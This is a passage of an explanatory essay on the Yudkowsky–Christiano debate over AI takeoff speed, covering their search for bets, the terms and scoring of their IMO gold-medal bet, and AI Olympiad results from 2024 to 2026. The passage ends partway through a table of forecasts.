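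Yudkowsky also expected AI to need at least one large new idea beyond GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, whereas Christiano thought bigger models with fairly routine changes would be enough. To find out what "large" meant, Christiano listed five possible design changes, and Yudkowsky classed several of them as large. Christiano pointed out that researchers were already making more than one large change a year by that standard, so the prediction couldn't distinguish his view from Yudkowsky's.

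Yudkowsky's most specific forecast was that AI would pass through the human range in less and less time from one task to the next. He thought this had already happened faster in Go than in chess. Christiano accepted at once and asked Yudkowsky to name a field, but he also expected these transitions to take years instead of decades. Yudkowsky expected that once someone collected the data, both men would extend the same shortening trend and each would say he had predicted the result.

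To forecast the next few years, Yudkowsky and Christiano both recommend doing what superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) do, which is mostly to extend existing trends.

Christiano thought the difference should show up anyway, because someone who thinks surprises are common should give each one a higher probability. He imagined giving something "crazy" a 5% chance while Yudkowsky gave it 20%. Over five independent questions like this, no surprises would favour Christiano by a ratio of (0.95/0.80)⁵, or about 2.4. Exactly one surprise would favour Yudkowsky by about 2. Neither result would be decisive, but they could repeat the exercise every year.

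Cotra similarly proposed that Yudkowsky and Christiano choose a basket of benchmarks and bet on how many would rise faster over two or three years than the growth in model size predicted. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but was nervous about how Christiano would define a break in a trend. He also thought that if asked for probabilities, they would both look up how often such trends had broken in the past and arrive at much the same number. He expected researchers to keep published scores rising steadily by aiming at them, whatever was happening to the abilities he cared about.

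This seems to be the deepest reason they found so little to bet on. Someone who believes the world is full of jumps can bet on that belief only if they are willing to predict jumps more or less often than the historical record shows, and Yudkowsky mostly wouldn't do that until the very end. Cotra found this odd, since anyone so confident about the end ought to disagree with ordinary forecasters about something earlier. Yudkowsky said he didn't think he knew much about the period before the end. He compared AI to something rising through the atmosphere, and said his more confident claims were about what happens after the turbulence subsides.

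Yudkowsky's position is coherent, just as a doctor can be sure that an untreated illness will be fatal without knowing how the patient will feel next month. But his confidence has to rest on arguments about AI, because a record of short-term forecasts can't support it.

### Settling before the end

After the Olympiad bet, Christiano tried to fix the bet on growth with a new version that used a threshold of 10% annual growth for four years and a date of 2045. Four years at exactly that rate would raise world output by 46%, well short of a doubling. Yudkowsky would win as soon as the end looked close enough to rule out four such years. Christiano's example was a year of 50% growth after a year of less than 10%. Yudkowsky would also win if it became clear enough that AI doing AI research would leave no time for a period of rapid growth.

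The rule lets Yudkowsky win while people are still alive to pay him, and a judge can check the numerical growth condition. He had worried about the effect of a pandemic rebound on the earlier version, but such a rebound could hardly reach 50% growth.

However, the growth condition is hard to meet. In the two-part model used for the doubling test, where AI output multiplies by *g* each year, world growth can go from below 10% to at least 50% the next year only if *g* is above 5.5. In the same model, a *g* of about 3 is enough for the world to fail the doubling test. If AI output quadruples every year, growth might be 9%, 33% and 100% in successive years, in which case the world would fail the doubling test but Yudkowsky would not win early.

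Yudkowsky's main scenario wouldn't trigger it either, since growth stays ordinary in that scenario until everyone dies. He would have to rely on the other condition, which needs a judge willing to declare that the end is near. Christiano found it unsatisfying that the bet had somewhat arbitrary conditions and paid out only just before the end. Relaxing the 2045 date would raise Christiano's probability but make it even harder for Yudkowsky to win. A higher growth threshold would lower Christiano's probability, and he thought they would probably learn more by disagreeing about more likely events.

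They disagreed about how much winning a bet that late would matter. Yudkowsky saw "some tiny utility" in someone declaring him right six months before the end. Christiano said he cared a lot about those six months, but he expected the truth to be fairly clear by then even without a bet.

Another remedy is for the sceptic to pay first, as in Yudkowsky's 2017 wager with the economist Bryan Caplan. Suppose a sceptic gives Dan $100 today, and Dan must pay back $200 in ten years if AI hasn't destroyed the world. At 4% interest, $200 in ten years is worth about $135 now, so Dan expects to gain if he thinks the chance of survival is below 74%. He gets the money while he can still spend it, and the sceptic only has to trust him to repay.

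Payment in advance solves the problem of collecting, but it wouldn't have given Yudkowsky and Christiano what they wanted. A bet on the end of the world tests how likely disaster is and when it will come. People who expect disaster within ten years should take the same side whether they expect a smooth takeoff or a sudden one. Yudkowsky and Christiano could have bet on growth this way instead, with Christiano paying now and Yudkowsky repaying more if the years of fast growth came. Yudkowsky would then have the money, but onlookers would still have no evidence for his view until the end.

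### Who can claim credit

The search was tense partly because it began as a quarrel over who had already been right. In his commentary on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that the people it convinced were the sort who had been caught "flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2. Christiano replied that AlphaGo hadn't surprised him and that GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's.

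This was why Christiano insisted that Yudkowsky predict events before claiming credit for them. He recognised that, by the same principle, ordinary years can't count against Yudkowsky's view, because it predicted them.

Yudkowsky replied that Christiano didn't need an opponent. He could write down his view of the next five years and get credit if it came true, as Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, had done by predicting GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano objected that a list of forecasts is hard to score alone. If two of twenty unusual things on the list happen, a reader can't tell whether that is a good result without knowing what probabilities someone else would have given. Yudkowsky's suggestion was workable, because public forecasting sites can supply those probabilities, but it wouldn't have tested his own view.

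Christiano apologised for his tone and said that if betting turned out to be a poor use of time, he had been wrong to claim the high ground. He also thought it was fair that Yudkowsky had decided not to spend effort learning to beat superforecasters in particular fields just to prove his virtue as a thinker.

Yudkowsky still claimed a looser kind of record, saying that events since 2008 had gone more his way than Robin Hanson's and that his early judgement of AGI's importance had held up well. One commenter objected that such claims leave far too much room to decide afterwards what counts as a success. The commenter asked instead for a log score, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities a forecaster gave to what happened. The commenter followed up in May 2022 with a post called *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, and wanted to reserve the phrase "track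 record" for things like forecasts on Metaculus.

A reader replied that the critic was applying this standard unevenly, because the critic had shared Ben Garfinkel's claim that Yudkowsky had a bad track record, and that claim also rested on qualitative predictions. The reader also thought the narrow definition left out most of the evidence about people's judgement, such as the chemist Linus Pauling's scientific achievements and his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C.

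The reader is right that loose predictions should count in both directions or in neither. But even if Yudkowsky did better than Hanson, that is little evidence about his dispute with Christiano, because Hanson expected the transition to take decades or centuries, and Christiano also predicted faster progress than that. By the time of the 2022 post, Yudkowsky had at least given one probability that could be graded with a log score, for the Olympiad.

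## The Olympiad bet and how it was settled

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students that began in 1959. Each country sends a team of six, but the contestants work alone. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems with pen and paper. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, which deals with counting and arranging things. Contestants have to write full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

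About half the contestants win a medal and about 8% win gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The score needed for gold varies from year to year, but it usually takes five complete solutions and sometimes only four. The problems get harder within each day, so problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest and problems 3 and 6 the hardest.

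The IMO Grand Challenge asked AI researchers to build a system that could win gold under contest conditions. Solutions earned no partial credit, and the developers had to release the system as open-source software before the first day of the contest.

### A forecast in a comment thread

The bet began in the public comments on the 2021 discussions. Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't be surprised at all if AI solved a series of theorem-proving problems in 2023 and then met the Grand Challenge in 2024. A reader replied that Metaculus gave the challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025, with a median date of 2039. The reader thought this would make a great bet, partly because the challenge already had written rules.

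Yudkowsky answered that his probability was "at least 16%", twice the Metaculus figure, though he hadn't yet looked into the subject. He then noticed the open-source requirement and called it a foolish obstacle, since a company might have the necessary AI and not release it. He restated his forecast as a more than 16% chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. He suggested that a system could show this by solving past Olympiad problems it hadn't trained on. Christiano didn't care about open-sourcing either, so they dropped that condition.

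Another reader wanted an event that Yudkowsky considered likely and Christiano considered unlikely. Yudkowsky expected it to be extremely hard to find anything in the next five years that he put at 75% and Christiano at 25%. So both men thought an AI probably wouldn't win gold, and they disagreed only about how surprising a win would be.

Christiano had competed at the IMO in 2008. His first reaction was that gold was much more than five years away, and he gave it 4%. He thought that easy automation, without any deep learning, could perhaps already solve 5–10% of Olympiad problems. Modest progress and a fairly serious effort might raise that to 20–40%, which would put a bronze medal within reach. But as he remembered it, gold usually required solving five of the six problems, and he thought the last few were far harder than the first three.

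He then looked at the papers from 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very impressive theorem prover would do on each. He thought gold was unlikely in 2013, 2014, 2016 and 2020, and tough but possible in 2012, 2017, 2018 and 2019. He could picture a machine winning it in 2011 and 2015. He was most surprised by how often four solutions had been enough for gold. In 2011, a machine could have left out two problems and still won gold, and he thought brute force might solve even the two in the hardest positions.

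An AI would also get several attempts. If two exams in ten suit a machine, the chance that at least one of four does is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Someone would still have to build a very strong system by then, but winning gold could depend partly on getting a suitable exam. Christiano therefore applied his 4% estimate to a harder target, solving the hardest problem on the exam, and raised his estimate for gold to 8%.

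In 2025, he called his first estimate a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He had changed it within a week, before seeing any new AI progress, so he didn't think the revision was much evidence about AI forecasting.

During the exchange, he also estimated that if an AI did win gold, it would have only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems. He guessed that Yudkowsky would go higher, perhaps to 50%, because Yudkowsky thought an AI might jump straight past the human level. Yudkowsky didn't commit to a figure.

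### The terms of February 2022

In early 2022, OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved many problems from American school contests and two from the IMO. This prompted Christiano to publish the two forecasts together, clarify them and give Yudkowsky a last chance to change his. The main claim was that an AI built before the contest could win gold at the IMO in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of the Grand Challenge. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky 16% or more.

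Christiano's separate 4% was for an AI solving the "hardest problem" at one of those contests under the same conditions. He fixed a rule for identifying it:

- The hardest problem is normally problem 6.
- It is problem 3 instead if problem 6 is geometry.
- It is also problem 3 if problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra.

The rule reflects Christiano's view of which problems are easy for machines. Many geometry problems and some standard types of algebra problem reduce to mechanical calculation, while hard combinatorics problems tend to need an idea specific to the problem. He would have preferred to choose after seeing the paper, but he thought it better to commit to a procedure.

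Readers soon found weaknesses in the forecast. One pointed out that the people who set the Olympiad have no reason to make problems hard for machines. Problem 3 in 2005 was an inequality that suitable software could prove in one line. Christiano accepted the point. He estimated about a 10% chance that an inequality in three variables would take the hardest position at one of the four contests, and perhaps a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it. This route alone therefore had a 5% chance, more than the 4% he had given the whole claim. He didn't revise the forecast, but said it would be fair to count it against him if he lost this way.

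The reader thought an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest problem" than to win gold. Another reader, who had served on the jury of a competition considered harder than the IMO, argued the opposite. In 2015, the five easiest problems included two in geometry and two of other types that a programmer could write dedicated solvers for. A specialised program might have scored 35 points that year without coming close to solving the combinatorics in problem 6.

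Lower medals didn't count. Christiano thought a bronze or silver was much more likely than a gold and estimated the chance at about 20%, but he said he hadn't really thought about that number. He wouldn't give Yudkowsky any credit for such a result unless Yudkowsky committed to a prediction about it too.

### How the bet was scored

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked bits of credit as forecasters, not money. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit, if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits, if none did. Christiano rounded his figure to an eighth of a bit.

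The amounts are so unequal because both men thought a gold was unlikely. Christiano would probably win, but only a small amount. On average, Yudkowsky gains if the true chance of a gold is above about 12%, and Christiano gains if it is below that.

The same score can be expressed as a bet in which each man starts with 1,000 units of credit. Christiano risks 333 units and Yudkowsky about 45. If there is a gold, Yudkowsky ends up with twice as much credit as Christiano. If there isn't, Christiano ends up with about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky.

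Christiano at first suggested that people who had trusted both men equally should change their trust by these same factors. A reader objected that this was far too strong for a question neither man had spent much time on, and suggested factors of 1.05 and 1.005 instead. Christiano basically agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote. The bit measures how the two stated probabilities compared, but how much it should change anyone's trust in either man's view of AI is a separate judgement.

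The words "at least" were also a problem, because the formula needs a single number and a forecaster who says "at least 16%" could later claim to have meant 30%. Christiano thought Yudkowsky would probably want more than one bit for a gold, and asked him to name a higher figure in advance if so. At 30%, Yudkowsky would have gained 1.9 bits for a gold but lost 0.39 without one. Christiano emailed him about it and then treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

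A reader had meanwhile posted a question about the bet to Manifold, a prediction site where people trade with play money and the price of a share works as a probability. Soon after it opened, one trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40%, still well above both men's forecasts. The trader thought this was a good trade but disliked locking up play money for years, which is a common reason why prices on distant questions can stay wrong.

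### The silver-medal score in 2024

No AI had reached the silver standard before July 2024. That month, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points on that year's IMO problems, according to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Gold started at 29 points, which 58 of the 609 human contestants reached.

One system, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. It proposed answers, searched for steps that would prove or disprove them, and trained on each proof that passed the check. It trained on millions of problems in the weeks before the contest, and during the contest it continued to train on its own variations of the contest problems. The other system, AlphaGeometry 2, combined a language model with a program that makes geometric deductions by fixed rules.

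AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4 in 19 seconds. Neither system could solve the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected that year's problems, marked the solutions by the IMO's rules.

The result fell one point short of gold. The same score would have won gold in a year with a threshold of 28, but it still wouldn't have met the terms of the bet. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have four and a half hours to solve three. People had also translated the problems into formal language by hand before the systems started.

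AlphaProof solved problem 6, the hardest on the paper for human contestants, only five of whom solved it. This didn't count against Christiano's 4% forecast, because his rule selects problem 3 when problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra. Problem 6 was algebra because it asked about a functional equation, an equation whose unknown is a function. Problem 3 was combinatorics, and neither system solved it. The solution to problem 6 would also have missed the time limit if it was among those that took days.

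The problem that counted as hardest under the rule was an odd choice, but the rule worked as Christiano had intended, because he doubted that machines could do hard combinatorics. He later wrote that the problems DeepMind solved matched well with the types he had expected to be easier for AI, and that solving those types would be enough for gold in perhaps 10–20% of years.

### The rules for the last contest

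The 2024 result raised the market's price to about 69%, and the price later passed 80%. Traders began to argue over whether a newer model could settle the question by taking the 2024 exam late. Christiano replied in the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest.

Shortly before that contest, he posted detailed rules for deciding whether he had lost. They appear in a copy of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* from 12 July 2025, when the price had fallen back to 45%. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had solved enough of the 2025 problems fully correctly to win gold.

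The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language. It could produce many drafts but had to choose one proof per problem for marking. People could translate the problems into a formal language, provided the translation didn't make them easier for a human contestant or supply any part of the answer.

Christiano expected AI companies to mark their own attempts and would accept their conclusion if it looked defensible. He did not want to quibble over whether a solution deserved six points or seven. If there was serious doubt about the marks and no defensible claim to a gold medal, he would settle the bet at his own probability that the answers deserved one.

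**Time.** The system had four and a half hours for each day's problems. If a company gave times only for the problems it had solved, Christiano would assume that the system had divided the remaining time equally among the rest. For example, if it solved problem 4 almost instantly, problems 5 and 6 would get two and a quarter hours each. A two-hour solution to problem 5 would then count, but a three-hour solution wouldn't, unless the system had an explicit method for dividing its time. If a company wouldn't give any times and the system seemed to depend on enormous amounts of computing, he would assume that it had exceeded the limit.

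The developers had to write the software, set up the computers and choose which version to use before the contest. They couldn't adjust the system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best one. But they could run many approaches in parallel if an automated rule chose among them. Christiano would give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week of the contest and there was no clear sign of tampering.

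These rules did not resolve one old ambiguity. Yudkowsky had spoken of a capability existing "by end of 2025", whereas Christiano's 8% was for an AI built before the July contest. Christiano would have given about 10% if companies had until December to attempt the 2025 paper, which would have cut Yudkowsky's gain to about 0.7 bits. He would have given a much higher probability if any past paper counted at any time. He hoped Yudkowsky would accept the July version, but admitted that claiming victory based on a later attempt wouldn't be crazy. The market would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged success.

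### The gold-medal scores in 2025

On 19 July, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that the company's unreleased experimental language model had reached gold-medal level. According to his announcement, which Willison (2025) quoted that day in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points.

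OpenAI arranged the marking itself. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed on the score. The company published the proofs so other mathematicians could look for mistakes, though many readers found the clipped style hard to follow.

Google DeepMind announced on 21 July that its system had also scored 35 points. The system was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the Gemini language model explores several possible solutions at once before answering. Luong and Lockhart reported that it had worked directly from the official problems in ordinary language and finished within the time limit. DeepMind had trained it further on mathematical reasoning and had given it a collection of high-quality solutions to other problems and some general advice on how to approach the IMO.

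The IMO's own coordinators marked DeepMind's answers by the criteria they used for students, and its president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. This is stronger evidence for the score than OpenAI could offer for its own. But the IMO didn't check the model or how DeepMind ran it, so the public has to rely on each company's word that its model worked within the time limit and without human help.

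Both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6 (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Both therefore scored exactly 35, the threshold for gold that year. Problem 6 was combinatorics, so it counted as the "hardest problem" under Christiano's rule, which skips problem 6 only when it is geometry or algebra.

The mathematician Terence Tao urged caution about comparing such results with those of students. He pointed out that a team of school students could do far better if its leader gave them days instead of hours, rewrote the questions, let them work together or submitted only the best of their six answers. A leader could also withdraw the team quietly if it did badly. Tao said he wouldn't comment on results that companies had reported themselves without disclosing their methods before the contest.

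Christiano's rules addressed some of these worries by setting a time limit, restricting the rewriting of problems, and preventing people from choosing the best of many separate attempts. They did not address quiet withdrawals, because one company's success was enough, however many others had failed. That is reasonable for a bet on whether some AI could succeed, though it would be a poor way to measure how reliably AI could do so.

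### Yudkowsky's win

The two results left little room for dispute under the bet's rules. Both systems solved five problems completely, so partial credit didn't matter. Both companies reported keeping to the time limit and announced their scores within a week of the exams, which left little time to adjust a system and try again. Outsiders couldn't verify that either company had fixed its system in advance, but Christiano had promised the benefit of the doubt on this point. Neither company had released its system before the contest, so the Grand Challenge in its original open-source form remained unmet.

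The market's price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. Some readers of Christiano's 2022 post thought Yudkowsky had effectively won, though one doubted that OpenAI's result yet met the bet's standards. Christiano then confirmed that an AI had won gold, so Yudkowsky won his one bit and the market resolved to yes.

The bet scored only the question for which both men had given a number, so Christiano gained nothing against Yudkowsky from his other two forecasts, though both favored what happened. If Yudkowsky had accepted the 50% that Christiano guessed for a perfect score given a gold medal, Christiano would have won back log₂(0.80/0.50), or about 0.7 bits.

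| Claim | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest wins gold at an IMO in 2022–2025, within the time limits | 8% | 16% | Yes, in July 2025 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| An AI solves the "hardest problem" at one of those contests, under the same conditions | 4% | No figure | No | None |
| An AI that wins gold solves all six problems | 20% | No figure | No, both systems solved five | None |

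## What the Olympiad result shows about jumps in progress

In February 2022, Christiano wrote that an AI gold medal at the Olympiad might raise his probability of a hard (discontinuous) takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He expected somewhat smaller changes if AI won gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. Both conditions were met, as the only golds came in 2025 and both systems that won them failed on problem 6.

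### The update Christiano planned

Christiano's figures imply how likely he thought a gold was under each kind of takeoff. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a gold under one view as the probability of that view after a gold, times the overall probability of a gold, divided by the probability of the view beforehand:

- If takeoff is discontinuous: 0.50 × 0.08 / 0.30 ≈ 13%
- If takeoff is continuous: 0.50 × 0.08 / 0.70 ≈ 6%

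The likelihood ratio is about 2.3, or 1.2 bits in favour of a discontinuous takeoff. It is based on how likely Christiano thought the result would be in each of two kinds of future, whereas Yudkowsky's one bit of credit came from comparing his forecast with Christiano's.

| Claim | Before the bet | After a gold | After no gold | Likelihood ratio of a gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff will be discontinuous | 30% | 50% | 28% | 2.3 |
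| Transformative AI will arrive by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 24% | 2.0 |

Four years without a gold medal would barely have changed his beliefs about takeoff, because he expected AI to fail either way, with an implied probability of 87% if takeoff is discontinuous and 94% if it is continuous.

The ratio of 2.3 is probably too high for what happened. Christiano's 8% covered any gold, including the weaker kind, for which he planned a smaller change without saying how much smaller. A ratio of 1.5, for instance, would raise his probability from 30% to 39%.

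Even the full update wouldn't have led Christiano to share Yudkowsky's view. He probably used "hard takeoff" to mean a takeoff that fails his doubling test, since he had given both the same 30% chance. Smooth progress can fail that test too. He described a gold medal as evidence that takeoff would be limited by "sociological facts and engineering effort" rather than the slow, smooth scaling of machine learning. If so, an ability might stay out of reach for years because few people work on it, then arrive quickly once a company makes a serious attempt.

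Christiano also thought a gold medal would lend some support to Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. He believed people could see far enough ahead that a gold before 2026 should surprise them. If one came anyway, he had probably been too confident about other things as well.

### Why mathematics was a weak test

Christiano listed several reasons why the bet would reveal little about continuity. He expects continuous progress in crowded fields, but investment in theorem proving had always been low. He expects companies to invest heavily in economically important abilities before any takeoff, but proving theorems isn't one of them. He and Yudkowsky favoured similar methods for the task. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, so the result couldn't show whether relying on trends is wise. He called the bet mostly "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had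 never worked in.

In his comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano recalled that his main worry had been a traditional theorem prover winning gold, probably in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough. DeepMind's 2024 result came close to this. But the field changed before the bet ended, and the 2025 golds came from large language models, which by then were attracting more money and talent than any other kind of AI. The result therefore fits poorly with the mechanism behind his planned update, in which a neglected field leaps forward once someone pays attention to it. It bears more directly on whether progress is smooth in a crowded field.

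Two rival companies both scored 35 points on the 2025 exam. One might expect this where many competitors are close together, but it is weaker evidence of that than it looks. The contest takes place once a year, so every company makes its attempt at about the same time. The last problem was also much harder than the other five, so systems of quite different strength could all have scored 35.

In the same comment, Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics over the four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. This means he had thought there was about a one-in-ten chance of at least that much progress, which is close to the 8% he gave a gold. He wrote the comment before he knew he had lost, since *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) linked to it in early June, about six weeks before the contest. He admitted that overestimating the difficulty of the problems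 and wanting to stay consistent with his first guess had lowered his forecast, but he didn't think this was the main reason it was low.

The remark is about speed. An ability that improves steadily but twice as fast as forecasters expect will keep reaching milestones early without ever making a jump. Whether the gold was a jump depends on what AI systems could do shortly before it.

### The case that the gold was no jump

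The most detailed argument for continuity is in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on the MOHS scale, where 5 is easy by Olympiad standards and 50 is what Chen calls "brutal".

| Problem | Rating | Subject | How the gold-medal systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Combinatorics with some geometry | Replaced a short visual argument with a lot of algebra |
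| 2 | 20 | Geometry | Got through it by laborious calculation |
| 3 | 25 | Number theory | Took the same direct route as people |
| 4 | 15 | Number theory | Took the same direct route as people |
| 5 | 15 | Algebra | Took the same direct route as people |
| 6 | 50 | Combinatorics | Didn't find the right answer |

An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but this one had only one. Only one other Olympiad paper since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower for difficulty, and only two other problems in that period were as hard as problem 6. The result therefore places the systems' ability only within a very wide range, between "medium" and "brutal".

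Earlier systems had already reached the lower end of that range. In March 2025, language models at first did badly on the USAMO, a national contest with the same format and similar difficulty. By May, Google had announced that its Deep Think mode had solved a USAMO problem rated 30, harder than any of the five it went on to solve in July. In 2024, AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40. Epoch AI pointed out that language models had no chance to match this at the 2025 Olympiad, because none of the problems was rated between 25 and 50.

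Publicly available models also made some progress on the 2025 Olympiad problems. *MathArena* (2025) tests models on contest problems as soon as they come out, before the answers can get into training data. The best public models scored slightly under 40%, or about 16 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 in at least one of its four attempts and earned substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5. For each attempt, the model wrote 32 drafts and picked one by judging a knockout between them, which was already a fairly expensive way to use a public model. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, claimed to have reached gold with Gemini 2.5 Pro by using a better procedure and no extra training, but nobody had verified this independently.

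The rise from under 40% to 83% looks like a leap, but Epoch AI thinks the main gain was in reliability, since each gold-medal system submitted one proof per problem and none of the five had a logical gap. A gain in reliability can look like a jump. Suppose a model has the same chance of solving each of the five easier problems, earns no partial credit, and needs all five for a gold. At 60% per problem, it averages 21 points but solves all five only 8% of the time (0.6⁵). At 90%, it averages 31.5 points and solves all five 59% of the time. Its average score rises by half, while its chance of a gold rises more than sevenfold.

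Problem 1 is the weak point in Epoch AI's argument. It was the easiest for people, but no public model solved it on MathArena. The solution depends on noticing that one of the lines in the problem must run along a side of a triangle, which reduces every larger case to the case of three lines. The gold-medal systems reached the same conclusion through paragraphs of algebra, and Epoch AI guessed that they only needed more time to think. That may be right, but their gold medals still depended on a problem that public models couldn't yet solve. Without it, both systems would have scored 28 points, which was a silver.

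Epoch AI hadn't expected language models to do this well either. Its *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), published before the contest, gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, and only a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or find a qualitatively creative solution. Two language models then solved problem 3, but only because it was much easier than usual. Epoch AI also gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result for that system, but the gold Google announced was for Gemini.

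In that essay, Epoch AI had also warned that medals are a "fickle metric" and that even a gold for AlphaProof might reveal nothing new. It said a silver or gold for a language model would show improvement at writing proofs, but the really interesting result would be creative problem-solving. Because Epoch AI had said beforehand which results would impress it, and didn't see them, its later verdict wasn't just an attempt to explain away a missed forecast.

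### The case that it was a surprise

The kind of system that won was more surprising than the score. Google replaced its specialised 2024 systems with a general-purpose model, The Express Tribune reported. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* considered generality the most impressive part of OpenAI's result, since the company claimed to have used only general techniques.

OpenAI's own staff had doubted that it would work. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei recalled that his colleague Noam Brown had asked him in his first week at the company when a model would win gold. Wei thought a gold in 2025 was really unlikely. About two months before the contest, Brown was willing to bet on a gold, and another OpenAI researcher said he would gladly take the other side at two-to-one odds, which implies he put the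 probability of a gold below a third. The researcher didn't place the bet because he thought it would be bad for morale.

A core team of three developed the technique. Wei said the ideas had begun to come together about six months earlier and that the final push took a couple of months. Some colleagues were sceptical until the early results came in. The team improved training on tasks whose results are hard to check automatically, let the model think for much longer, and ran many lines of reasoning in parallel.

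This looks a little like the kind of event Yudkowsky expects, in which a few people with a good idea suddenly get ahead. But the team relied on the work of many others at OpenAI, including the people who trained the underlying models, and Google got the same score without OpenAI's technique. Outsiders also can't tell whether the result involved the kind of large efficiency gain that Christiano had said would count against him, because neither company published the necessary figures. Sheryl Hsu, the third member of OpenAI's team, said they had used a lot of computing power on problem 6 alone.

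The longer record also looks gradual. In his announcement, Wei ordered mathematical tests by how long very good human solvers take on each problem: about 0.1 minutes for grade-school problems, 1 minute for a set of contest problems called MATH, 10 minutes for a US school contest called the AIME, and 100 minutes for the Olympiad. AI mastered the tests in that order, so there were visible steps. Brown recalled that companies were still reporting grade-school scores as a standard measure in 2024, so the later steps came very quickly.

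Wei thought a research problem might take people 1,500 hours, about a thousand times as long as an Olympiad problem takes them. A truly discontinuous result would have been a system that went straight from school contests to research mathematics. The 2025 models still failed problem 6, which Wei said he couldn't have solved even with months to think and a big hint.

### The scores from 2024 to 2026

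The next Olympiad took place in Shanghai in July 2026. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), had announced that their AI models solved all six problems. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credited Xiaohongshu with the first perfect score by an AI.

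| Contest | Best AI score announced | Type of system | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28 | Specialised systems, one of them using a formal language | Up to three days per problem |
| 2025 | 35 | General language models | 4.5 hours for three problems |
| 2026 | 42 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | A fixed time limit, according to press reports |

The evidence for the perfect scores comes from the companies' own announcements. Xiaohongshu said it had allowed no human intervention and that the Olympiad's organisers had graded the solutions. *Premieră mondială* (2026), from the Romanian outlet Jurnalul, also described both results as officially graded.

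Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, ran his own test on four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four got a perfect score of 42. This is weaker evidence because, according to Jurnalul, the graders were AI agents based on Anthropic's model Claude. But if even some of these results are right, several companies had reached a perfect score at about the same time.

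The scores of 28, 35 and 42 form a straight line, which is only weak evidence of smooth progress. Each step is one seven-point problem, the problems change every year, and a different mix of subjects could easily have moved any of the scores by that much. The scores also don't reflect the change from specialised to general systems in 2025, which someone who cares about generality might see as a large jump.

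Still, the sequence looks more like Christiano's picture than like a system that passes straight through the human range. AI reached the silver standard in 2024, barely reached gold in 2025 and, if the announcements are accurate, matched the best students in 2026. No year's best system was far ahead of the previous year's. Yudkowsky may still consider two years a short time to cross that range, but both men expected such crossings to get shorter.

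The 2026 results came too late for the bet, but they affect how much weight to put on the failure at problem 6, since that limitation seems to have lasted only one more year. They make mathematical progress look faster than it did in July 2025, but not less continuous. Future Olympiads will be little help in judging either speed or continuity, because scores are capped at 42, however far a system surpasses the students.

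### What other forecasters expected

Few forecasters in 2021 and 2022 expected a gold medal by 2025, whatever they thought about takeoff. The table also shows how opinion had changed by the months before the contest.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Metaculus community | About 8% by 2025 for the open-source Grand Challenge, with a median date of 2039 |
| February 2022 | Christiano | 8% for a gold in 2022–2025 |
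| February 2022 | Yudkowsky | 16% |
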